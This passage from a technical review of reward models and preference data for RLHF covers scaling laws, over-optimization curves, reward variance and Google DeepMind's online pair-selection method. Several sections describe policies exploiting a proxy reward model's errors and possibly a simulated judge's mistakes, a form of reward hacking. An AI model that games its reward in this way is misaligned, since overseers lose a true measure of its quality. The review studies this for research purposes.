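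A fairer comparison uses the same base model. With a rubric, Qwen3 8B scored 80.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2 for Skywork's model, which was trained from Qwen3 8B on 26 million pairs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style, the scores were 88.3 and 82.6. But Qwen3 8B already scored about 74.4 on RewardBench 2 without the rubric, so most of its ability to judge came from its earlier training, and the preference pairs mainly helped it apply that ability.

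*C2* (2026) trains Qwen3 8B to reason before it chooses, using fewer than 15,000 examples. These include helpful and misleading rubrics, all built from ordinary comparisons. The model scored 87.8 on RM-Bench, 6.5 points more than a version that learned to reason without rubrics. On average, it performed as well as that version did when given rubrics from a model four times larger.

Written criteria help most when the task has explicit requirements. On RewardBench 2's precise-instruction questions, the rubric-based model in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9, while Skywork's model scored 64.1. Skywork's model did better on the safety questions, 96.7 to 72.4, and had the higher average across three general benchmarks, 90.3 to 87.2.

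*Open Rubric System* (2026) saves preference data but uses more computation. It judges every pair of responses twice, once in each order, and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie. Comparing eight responses to one prompt takes 56 written judgments if every pair is included, while a conventional reward model needs eight scores.

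## How the quality of the trained policy grows with preference data

Developers collect comparisons to train a better policy, and a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks or held-out pairs is only an indirect sign of the policy's quality. Few experiments measure how the amount of preference data affects the policy itself. Gao and colleagues did so in a simulation that used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

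### How the gold score rises and falls

In place of the best-of-N curve, d(α − βd), Gao and colleagues fitted a different one for reinforcement learning, with d again the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d(α − β log d).

The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. After the peak it falls more slowly than the best-of-N curve, because log d grows more slowly than d. The formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested either fitted worse or needed an extra constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

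These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses it picked an answer about a tornado, and the learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 responses it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

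Random error in the learned reward explains only part of the average curve. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each point of learned reward gained by selection then raises the true reward by half a point on average, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

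Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses should delay the fall in gold score. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the formula gives an extra β · d · log k of gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. The paper does not test this prediction.

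### Two thousand comparisons to get started

Gao and colleagues held the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train it. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size stayed close to a loss of 0.69, the loss from giving both responses even odds, and optimizing against them hardly improved the gold score. Above that number, they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although other findings inside OpenAI reportedly contradicted this.

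Small datasets also give a network few updates, which could have been the obstacle rather than the lack of data. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons tested this, because it takes as many updates as one epoch on 8,000.

| Training data | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The three extra passes reduced the loss by only about 7% as much as 6,000 new comparisons did, and they left the gold score unchanged. The researchers chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, where new data helps most, so the advantage of new data over extra passes may be smaller for large datasets. The extra passes did no harm, unlike the repeated passes over InstructGPT's human labels, but the labels here were perfectly consistent, so there were no mistakes to memorize.

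α and β followed approximately logarithmic trends in proxy size, so the researchers could predict a proxy's peak gold score from its number of parameters. They found no such rule for the amount of data, where they write that the trends were "not as cleanly described". A developer could conclude from their results that more comparisons help, but could not predict how much another 10,000 would add.

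### A law for the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K limits the policy's quality, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Letting the policy move further from its starting point doesn't help when there are few comparisons, and neither does collecting more comparisons when the KL limit is tight.

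The rule comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy doesn't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The choice of which pairs to compare can't depend on them either.

The limit from the data takes four steps, here with p = 1:

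1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. They reveal nothing about any other response, so picking one of the others gives a reward of μ on average.
3. No policy can therefore do better on average than one that knows the true rewards of all 2M responses and picks the best.
4. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With m = 2M, the gain is at most σ√(2 log 2M).

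The fourth step has a short proof. Let Z be the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. For any positive t, exp(t · E[Z]) is at most E[exp(tZ)], because the exponential function curves upward. That in turn is at most the sum of the m separate averages of exp(t × draw), each of which equals exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ (log m)/t + t/2.

The bound is tightest at t = √(2 log m), where it equals √(2 log m). If only a fraction p of responses suit the prompt, 2M becomes 1 + 2pM, where the 1 accounts for the option of falling back on an average response.

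The limit from K has a similar proof. For any quantity f, the new policy's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of exp(f). Setting f to t times the reward's distance from μ gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2,

and the best choice of t makes the gain at most σ√(2K).

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank 774 responses. For large M, picking the best of them comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The model doesn't allow the choice of comparisons to depend on earlier results. Without that restriction, a knockout tournament could find the best of the 774 responses with 773 noiseless comparisons instead of 299,151. The law therefore doesn't directly apply to the thousandfold saving in labels that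 Google DeepMind projects from choosing comparisons during training.

Under this law, returns diminish quickly. A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.83 to 3.55, about a quarter. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 85 million comparisons.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had another Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each, and split these into 300 separate pairs. Each proxy trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every dataset size, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to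 8,192.

They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to exp(b × learned reward). This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

To compare possible laws, they fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to the results for ten dataset sizes. The table gives the R² for four choices of f under exponential tilting. Results for best-of-N were similar.

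| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label at random according to its Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. In their theory, such noise lowers the gain that M comparisons guarantee but does not change the form of the law. The fits were only slightly worse, which is consistent with the theory.

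### Doubts about the fit

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two fit equally well, except that log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favor √log M for both larger proxies when the labels are noiseless, but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under tilting when the labels are noisy.

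Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a gain that follows log M is hard to distinguish from one that follows √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the two curves agree at both ends of that range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They separate only with far more data. To improve the policy again by as much as it improved between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need a total of 30 million comparisons if the gain follows log M and 85 million if it follows √log M.

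In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the number of prompts rose along with the number of comparisons, from two prompts at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest. Hou and colleagues varied the two separately, using 11,000 mathematics problems with up to 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, covering more problems always gave a better reward model than including more solutions per problem. The improvement that Aouad and colleagues measured may therefore come largely from adding prompts. A developer with 300,000 comparisons on 300,000 different prompts might do considerably better than their curve predicts.

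Larger datasets also meant more training steps. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the early improvement may come from training longer, although the four-epoch test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates achieve little without new data.

The good fit is better evidence for the formula than for the argument behind it, because the theory matches the experiment only loosely. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but the experiment scored only new responses to new prompts, so the gains came entirely from the proxy's ability to generalize. The researchers describe p as a rough stand-in for this ability, but the fitted curves leave it out. They also checked the gold scores for four test prompts. None quite followed a normal distribution, because all four had a longer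 tail of low scores than of high ones.

The experiment also doesn't confirm the rule for choosing K. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8 nats, and log M passes 8 at about 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the formula implies that the gain should have leveled off there, but it kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. This is consistent with the theory, which gives the crossover only up to a constant factor. But without that constant, a developer can't use the formula to decide how far to optimize a policy.

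The researchers also used a model as the judge instead of a person, and they trained no policies. Best-of-N and tilting both choose among responses generated by the starting policy. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce responses that would almost never appear in 8,192 samples, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

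### Accurate reward models and mediocre policies

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one policy against each of 17 reward models, starting each run from a Tulu 3 8B model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the same starting policy. The two result columns below cover different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

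| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, with Tulu data in the training mix | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu line, Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

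Very inaccurate reward models clearly harmed the policy, and the worst one lowered its average by 16 points. But among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference, and the best policy overall came from one that scored only 55.5.

Two of the reward models in the first row were trained on the Tulu data at the highest learning rate, one for a single epoch and the other for three. The extra epochs lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 55.5 to 49.8 and the best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0, but the PPO result fell only from 60.7 to 60.2. Overtraining therefore hurt the reward model's ability to choose among finished responses but barely affected the policy trained with it.

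This may make the overtrained model look better than it is, because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, chosen by its benchmark results. If a policy improved and then deteriorated because of over-optimization, the table would show only the improvement. A developer without a reliable measure of true quality might stop training later and get a worse policy.

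The three Llama-based reward models had the highest accuracy of the 17 and were the best at picking from 16 responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage, though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained network and differ only in their later training. Rerunning PPO with these reward models and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did worse than their accuracy suggested, probably because PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix.

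It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. Reward models slightly favor responses from their own base model, but the Llama-based ones still ranked Tulu's responses better than the others did. The problem probably arose as the policy changed during training, or from something other than ranking. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

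Larger reward models seem to help somewhat. In the PPO experiments of Hou and colleagues, with four sampled responses per prompt, the starting policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. A 9-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 52.3, and a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5. These gains were much smaller than those from best-of-N with the same reward models. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model did better, and Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfit the noise in human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than a 7-billion-parameter one, and that the smaller model tended to make responses longer. In that paper too, a higher score on the first RewardBench did not reliably mean a better policy.

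The benefit of a reward model also depends on the size of the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured an average gain on reasoning tasks of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A set of comparisons that noticeably improves a small policy may therefore improve a large one only slightly.

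### The spread of scores

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to the three responses a policy is most likely to write, its ranking may be perfect, but training will change the policy only slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times higher, however accurate the reward model is.

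They tested this with an existing reward model as the gold standard and a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same prompts, varying the share of response pairs written by the policy itself and taking the rest from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did, but with compressed scores. They put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

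| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of policy training, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies increased the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly.

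The negative correlation may not be a general rule, because it comes from only seven reward functions, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow. Speed also isn't the same as final quality. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold model, and sometimes fell.

The first and third rows of the table matter most to someone buying comparisons. Both used the same number of comparisons, but taking them from the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses by 7 points and doubled the variance. It also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13 points, so a developer who tested only on outside data would have chosen the wrong reward model. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate on outside responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimization.

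The best reward model also varies with the policy. When four public reward models were used to train several different policies, no single reward model came first for all of them. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but this did not carry over to the gold reward.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

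Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but a policy doesn't suffer equally from every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed how reinforcement learning moves probability between responses. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score inside the policy (its logit), which determines how likely the policy is to write it. Training changes the logit at a rate of

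probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose a policy writes a poor response 39% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its average reward is 0.31. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.69, or 0.007. Even with perfectly accurate rewards, the policy at first moves mainly toward the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average reward drops to 0.01. The error helps, because the mediocre response's logit then falls and only the excellent one's rises. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre responses can delay training for an arbitrarily long time.

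A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response, because the error is multiplied by that low probability. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average score is also usually harmless, unless the response was actually one of the best.

These harmless kinds of error could explain why reward models with such different scores on RewardBench 2 produced equally good policies, but nobody has checked whether the less accurate models mostly made such errors. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. Across several model families, these usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak. Their proofs also assume a single prompt and exact calculations rather than sampled responses.

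A reward model's accuracy can also predict policy quality well when the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

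When a reward model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may predict the quality of the resulting policy better than the verdict does. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between such models' accuracy on one benchmark and policy quality, but 0.95 for a score that takes the written reasons into account. The difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

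## Google DeepMind's online method for choosing comparisons

Most of the experiments so far used offline collection, in which a developer gathers all the comparisons, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy. In online collection, the policy keeps improving while labels come in, so later pairs consist of its newer responses. Ziegler and colleagues used this approach in 2019, and Anthropic did later. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described an online method that updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels and uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. The researchers project that with a million labels, it would match offline training on a billion.

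### Choosing pairs for a fixed policy

The method builds on an earlier experiment at the same company. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left the policy unchanged and studied only which pairs of responses to label for the reward model. The policy, a small Google model called Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an algorithm picked two of them for labeling.

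The labels came from a simulated judge, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The judge drew each label at random according to its Bradley–Terry probability, so two labels for the same pair would agree only 62% of the time on average. If every pair were equally contentious, about a quarter of the labels would go against the response the judge favored.

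The reward model was a small network on top of Nano's frozen last layer, and the researchers updated it after every 32 labels. To measure progress, they had it pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts and calculated how often the judge would prefer its pick to an ordinary response from Nano. They compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- **Passive selection** takes two responses at random, which is the usual practice.
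- **Boltzmann selection** favors responses to which a single reward model gives high scores.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which several reward models disagree most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one of several reward models at random and takes its top-scoring response. It then keeps picking models at random until one has a different top response, and that becomes the other half of the pair.

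Infomax and double Thompson sampling need a measure of what the reward model has not yet learned. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and can give a different score for each value of z. Theirs was a set of ten small networks, with z determining which one to use. A penalty pulled each network toward its own random starting weights, so the ten networks' scores continued to differ wherever the data did not determine the score.

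Ordinary validation loss was nearly the same for this set as for a single network. The two differed when the researchers scored predictions for several labels jointly. Suppose half of the networks give response A a 90% chance of beating response B, and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, the same as from a single network that has learned nothing about the pair. If A then wins ten times in a row, the single network gives that outcome a probability of about 0.001, a loss of 6.9. The set gives it a probability of about 0.17, a loss of 1.7, because half of its networks give A a 90% chance each time.

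Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that passive selection reached with 30,000 labels, using only about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax uses labels to reduce any uncertainty, such as exactly how bad a response is when earlier labels have already shown it to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

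The researchers also varied how often they reused each comparison. They kept the latest 3,200 comparisons and trained on random batches of 32 from them. After each new batch of labels they took 1, 10 or 100 training steps, so each comparison was used about 1, 10 or 100 times. More steps helped infomax, but beyond some point they made the other three methods overfit and perform worse. It may therefore be possible to reuse pairs chosen for their uncertainty more times before overfitting, though Dwaracherla and colleagues give no figures for this.

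### One round of the 2026 method

In the 2026 experiment, the researchers also train the policy, a version of Google's Gemma with about 9 billion parameters. The simulated judge is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data. They use about 200,000 training prompts and measure the trained policy's win rate against its starting version, as assessed by the simulated judge.

They compare four methods. Offline training collects all the labels first, and periodic training goes back for new ones at intervals. Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every batch, without using uncertainty to choose the pairs. The full method, called information-directed exploration, adds that choice. One round of it goes as follows:

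1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, 100 versions of the reward model each predict the probability that the judge will prefer one response to the other.
3. For each prompt, the pair with the greatest variance among the 100 predictions goes to the judge.
4. The 64 new labels update the main reward model and then each of the 100 versions.
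5. The main reward model's scores update the policy, which writes the responses for the next round.

At one label per prompt, 20,000 labels take a little over 300 rounds.

Running 100 separate reward models of this size would take a lot of compute, so all the versions share one backbone, the large network that processes the prompt and response. Each version adds two small networks on top. One has random weights that never change, while the other learns from the labels. For responses like those already labeled, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one's arbitrary scores. For unfamiliar responses, those scores go uncorrected, so the 100 predictions stay spread out. The small networks add less than 5% to the parameter count, and training them doesn't change the backbone.

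Two invented pairs show how the variance works. Suppose someone asks where to keep tomatoes, and the first pair of answers is "In the fridge" and "On the counter". Half of the 100 versions give the fridge a 0.9 probability of winning, and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5 and every prediction is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16.

The second pair is "On the counter" and "Keep them on the counter". Half of the versions give the shorter answer a 55% chance of being preferred, and half give it 45%. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is only 0.05², or 0.0025. A single reward model that predicted the average would treat the two pairs alike, but a label on the first pair carries about 0.53 bits of information about which half of the versions is right, compared with 0.007 bits for the second. If every version gives one answer a 95% chance, the variance is zero, so the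 method also avoids collecting labels it can already predict.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement to lower a response's reward during policy training, while Google DeepMind's method uses it to choose which pair a judge sees. Pairs on which the versions disagree don't always produce useful labels, because judges may be divided on them too. *AERO* (2026), a later online method, also uses disagreement within an ensemble to try to send fewer queries to the judge.

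The researchers' own examples resemble the tomato example. For a question about whether a comment on water intake was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers computed these variances before any training on labels, when the variance comes from random weights and can only reflect how differently the backbone represents the two responses. In the first rounds, the method therefore mostly picks responses that differ in content. It can use information from the labels only in later rounds.

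This selection rule is essentially infomax, which fell behind in the 2024 experiment. It may work better here because there are fewer poor responses to be uncertain about. In 2024 it chose from 100 responses by a policy that never improved, so some were always poor. In 2026 it chooses from 16 responses by a policy that is improving, so fewer of them should be poor as training goes on. The new experiment doesn't include double Thompson sampling, so it is unclear whether that would have done better.

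### The constant in the policy's training signal

The policy learns through a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Each response used in training has a signal that makes the response more likely if positive and less likely if negative. According to the researchers, the quality of a policy commonly collapses during this kind of training. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. For example, a constant of 0.05 changes a good response's signal from +0.30 to +0.35 and a bad response's signal from −0.30 to −0.25.

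In standard REINFORCE, a constant makes no difference on average, so it isn't obvious why this should help. Suppose a policy writes response A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A signal of 1 on A raises A's logit by 0.2 (one minus its probability), and the same signal on B lowers A's logit by 0.8. Since A comes up four times as often, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The cancellation depends on training on a random sample of the policy's responses. The 2026 method instead pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and the second-highest with the second-lowest, so the constant can have a lasting effect.

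One possible explanation of its benefit is that lowering the probability of a bad response shifts probability to other text, including text worse than anything the policy has produced so far. The reward model has not been trained on such text. If updates raise the probabilities of responses more than they lower them, more of the probability stays on responses that the policy produces.

### Updating online and choosing pairs

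The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, points out that periodic and online training both did much better than offline training with the same number of labels, but neither matched the full method. So some of the tenfold saving in labels comes from collecting them on the policy's newer responses, and some from choosing which of those responses to compare.

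It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from choosing pairs, because the full method also changes the reward model. Plain online training uses a single linear layer to turn the backbone's output into a score, while the full method's main reward model uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Part of the improvement may come from this larger network. The effect is probably modest, since Dwaracherla and colleagues saw no substantial gain from widening a two-layer network from 128 units to as many as 2,048, but they did not compare these networks with a single linear layer.

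The 2024 experiment separates the two effects better. All four of its selection methods updated the reward model equally often and used the same fixed policy, so its tenfold saving came from choosing pairs and from the ensemble needed to choose them. That figure is for double Thompson sampling. Infomax saved less at that level of performance, so adding a continually updated policy to it would not necessarily save far more than tenfold.

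*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of new responses without any selection of pairs. The researchers ran four rounds of feedback with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized the policy against it.

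They compared training the reward model on only the latest round of comparisons, on an equally large sample from all rounds so far, and on everything collected so far. Using everything gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as either of the other two, so its advantage probably comes mostly from quantity and much less from mixing old comparisons with new ones.

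Averaging the scores of the reward models from all four rounds was not a good substitute for pooling the data. With the small proxies, averaging did about as well as using only the latest reward model. But with proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging came close to matching pooled data by the fourth round.

New responses helped even when the training set didn't grow. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. But by then the project had used 4,000 labels in total. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons collected at once from the starting policy, so their results can't show how many labels a developer saves by collecting in rounds.

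The gains shrank after three rounds. Gains also shrink in the formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated rounds, where the second round adds 0.69 times β · d to the gold score, the third 0.41 times and the fourth 0.29 times. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes reward models of constant quality, while pooling improves them with each round.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from its original version in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier over-optimization. Each round trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, which gave it ample time to exploit the reward model's errors. This may be less of a problem for Google DeepMind's 2026 method, which also continues with the same policy throughout but collects new labels after every policy update. Those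 labels can correct an error in the reward model before the policy has moved far.

### The projected thousandfold saving

The saving of about 1,000 times at a million labels is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rates of offline training and of the full method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately to each method. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%. From there, each doubling of the labels reduces the share of comparisons the policy loses by a fixed proportion, and a larger b means a larger reduction.

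Two methods have the same win rate when (n/a)^b is the same for both. Let r be the full method's b divided by offline training's b. If the full method gets 50 times as many labels, offline training needs 50^r times as many to match its win rate. In the measured result, the full method with 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000, so the projection for the full method at a million labels, 50 times as many, depends only on r.

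| Ratio r | Offline labels needed to match a million | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

A thousandfold saving therefore requires the full method's b to be about 2.2 times that of offline training. Lowering the ratio to 2 halves the saving, so a small error in fitting the curves can greatly change the estimated saving. A billion offline labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 in the headline comparison, and would require 5,000 labels per prompt if there were only 200,000 prompts.

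The same calculation, run backward with r at 2.18, implies that the full method would have had almost no advantage at 3,000 labels, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues found a tenfold saving at about that number. The models and methods differ, so this doesn't refute the projection, but the two experiments together give no sign that the saving grows with the number of labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues thought they saw such growth within their own curves, though they called the evidence inconclusive.

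The advantage of online labels will probably grow somewhat, because they always concern what the policy currently writes. Offline labels describe the starting policy's responses, so they become less relevant as the trained policy moves away from it. The square-root-log law of Aouad and colleagues doesn't determine how far the advantage extends, because it assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing the rewards.

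Another problem is that the fitted curves approach a win rate of 100%, while real ones may level off sooner. All four curves in the 2024 experiment did, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The saving will be smaller than projected if the full method levels off before a million labels. But if offline training levels off at a lower win rate than the full method, no number of offline labels will be enough to match it, and the saving becomes infinite.

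Because of that possibility, a ratio of labels may be a poor measure of the policy's quality. If b is 0.1 for offline training, a thousandfold increase in labels halves the share of comparisons the policy loses. So if offline training on a million labels gave a win rate of 80%, the full method with the same million would give 90%. This would be a substantial improvement, but "1,000 times more efficient" makes it sound much larger. A developer with a budget for a million labels would be choosing between these two win rates.

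### Simulated judges and human ones

The simulated judge both supplies the labels and determines the win rate. A method that learns the judge's preferences from a tenth of the labels may also learn the judge's mistakes sooner, and exploiting those mistakes would look like progress because it would raise the win rate. The Weekly Salt reasonably considers the tenfold reduction in labels well supported within the simulation but is less sure that the trend would hold with human annotators, other prompts or stronger base models.

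The researchers also published a few responses, which they picked as simple and extreme cases. One prompt is a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds, with a correct answer of 50 km. The policy from offline training set up the right equations, solved them incorrectly, and concluded that none of the choices fit. The policy from the full method answered 50 km. These examples don't show how often such differences occur.

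The saving could be smaller with human judges, for a reason the simulation may not capture. The pairs that a reward model is most unsure about may also be hard for people, for instance when two long answers reach different conclusions and the judge has to check both. If people make more mistakes on these pairs than on random ones, each selected label will be less useful.

The online method also limits the speed of labeling, because each batch of 64 pairs depends on the labels from the one before. Offline, any number of people can label different pairs at the same time. If collecting a batch took ten minutes, 20,000 labels would take a little over two days of continuous work, and a million would take about three and a half months. Larger batches would shorten this, but the reward model would then choose more of the pairs using outdated information.

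The method also chooses only between responses, not between prompts. The researchers suggest choosing prompts too, which could matter a lot, because Hou and colleagues got better reward models by covering more problems than by adding solutions to the same ones. Other groups can't repeat the experiment exactly because the prompts are private and the published description of the method is incomplete.

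## Tests of active selection against random choice

Google DeepMind's tenfold reduction in the labels needed suggests that active selection, which uses the current model to choose comparisons, can work very well. But other experiments had mixed results, and random choice did better in several of them.

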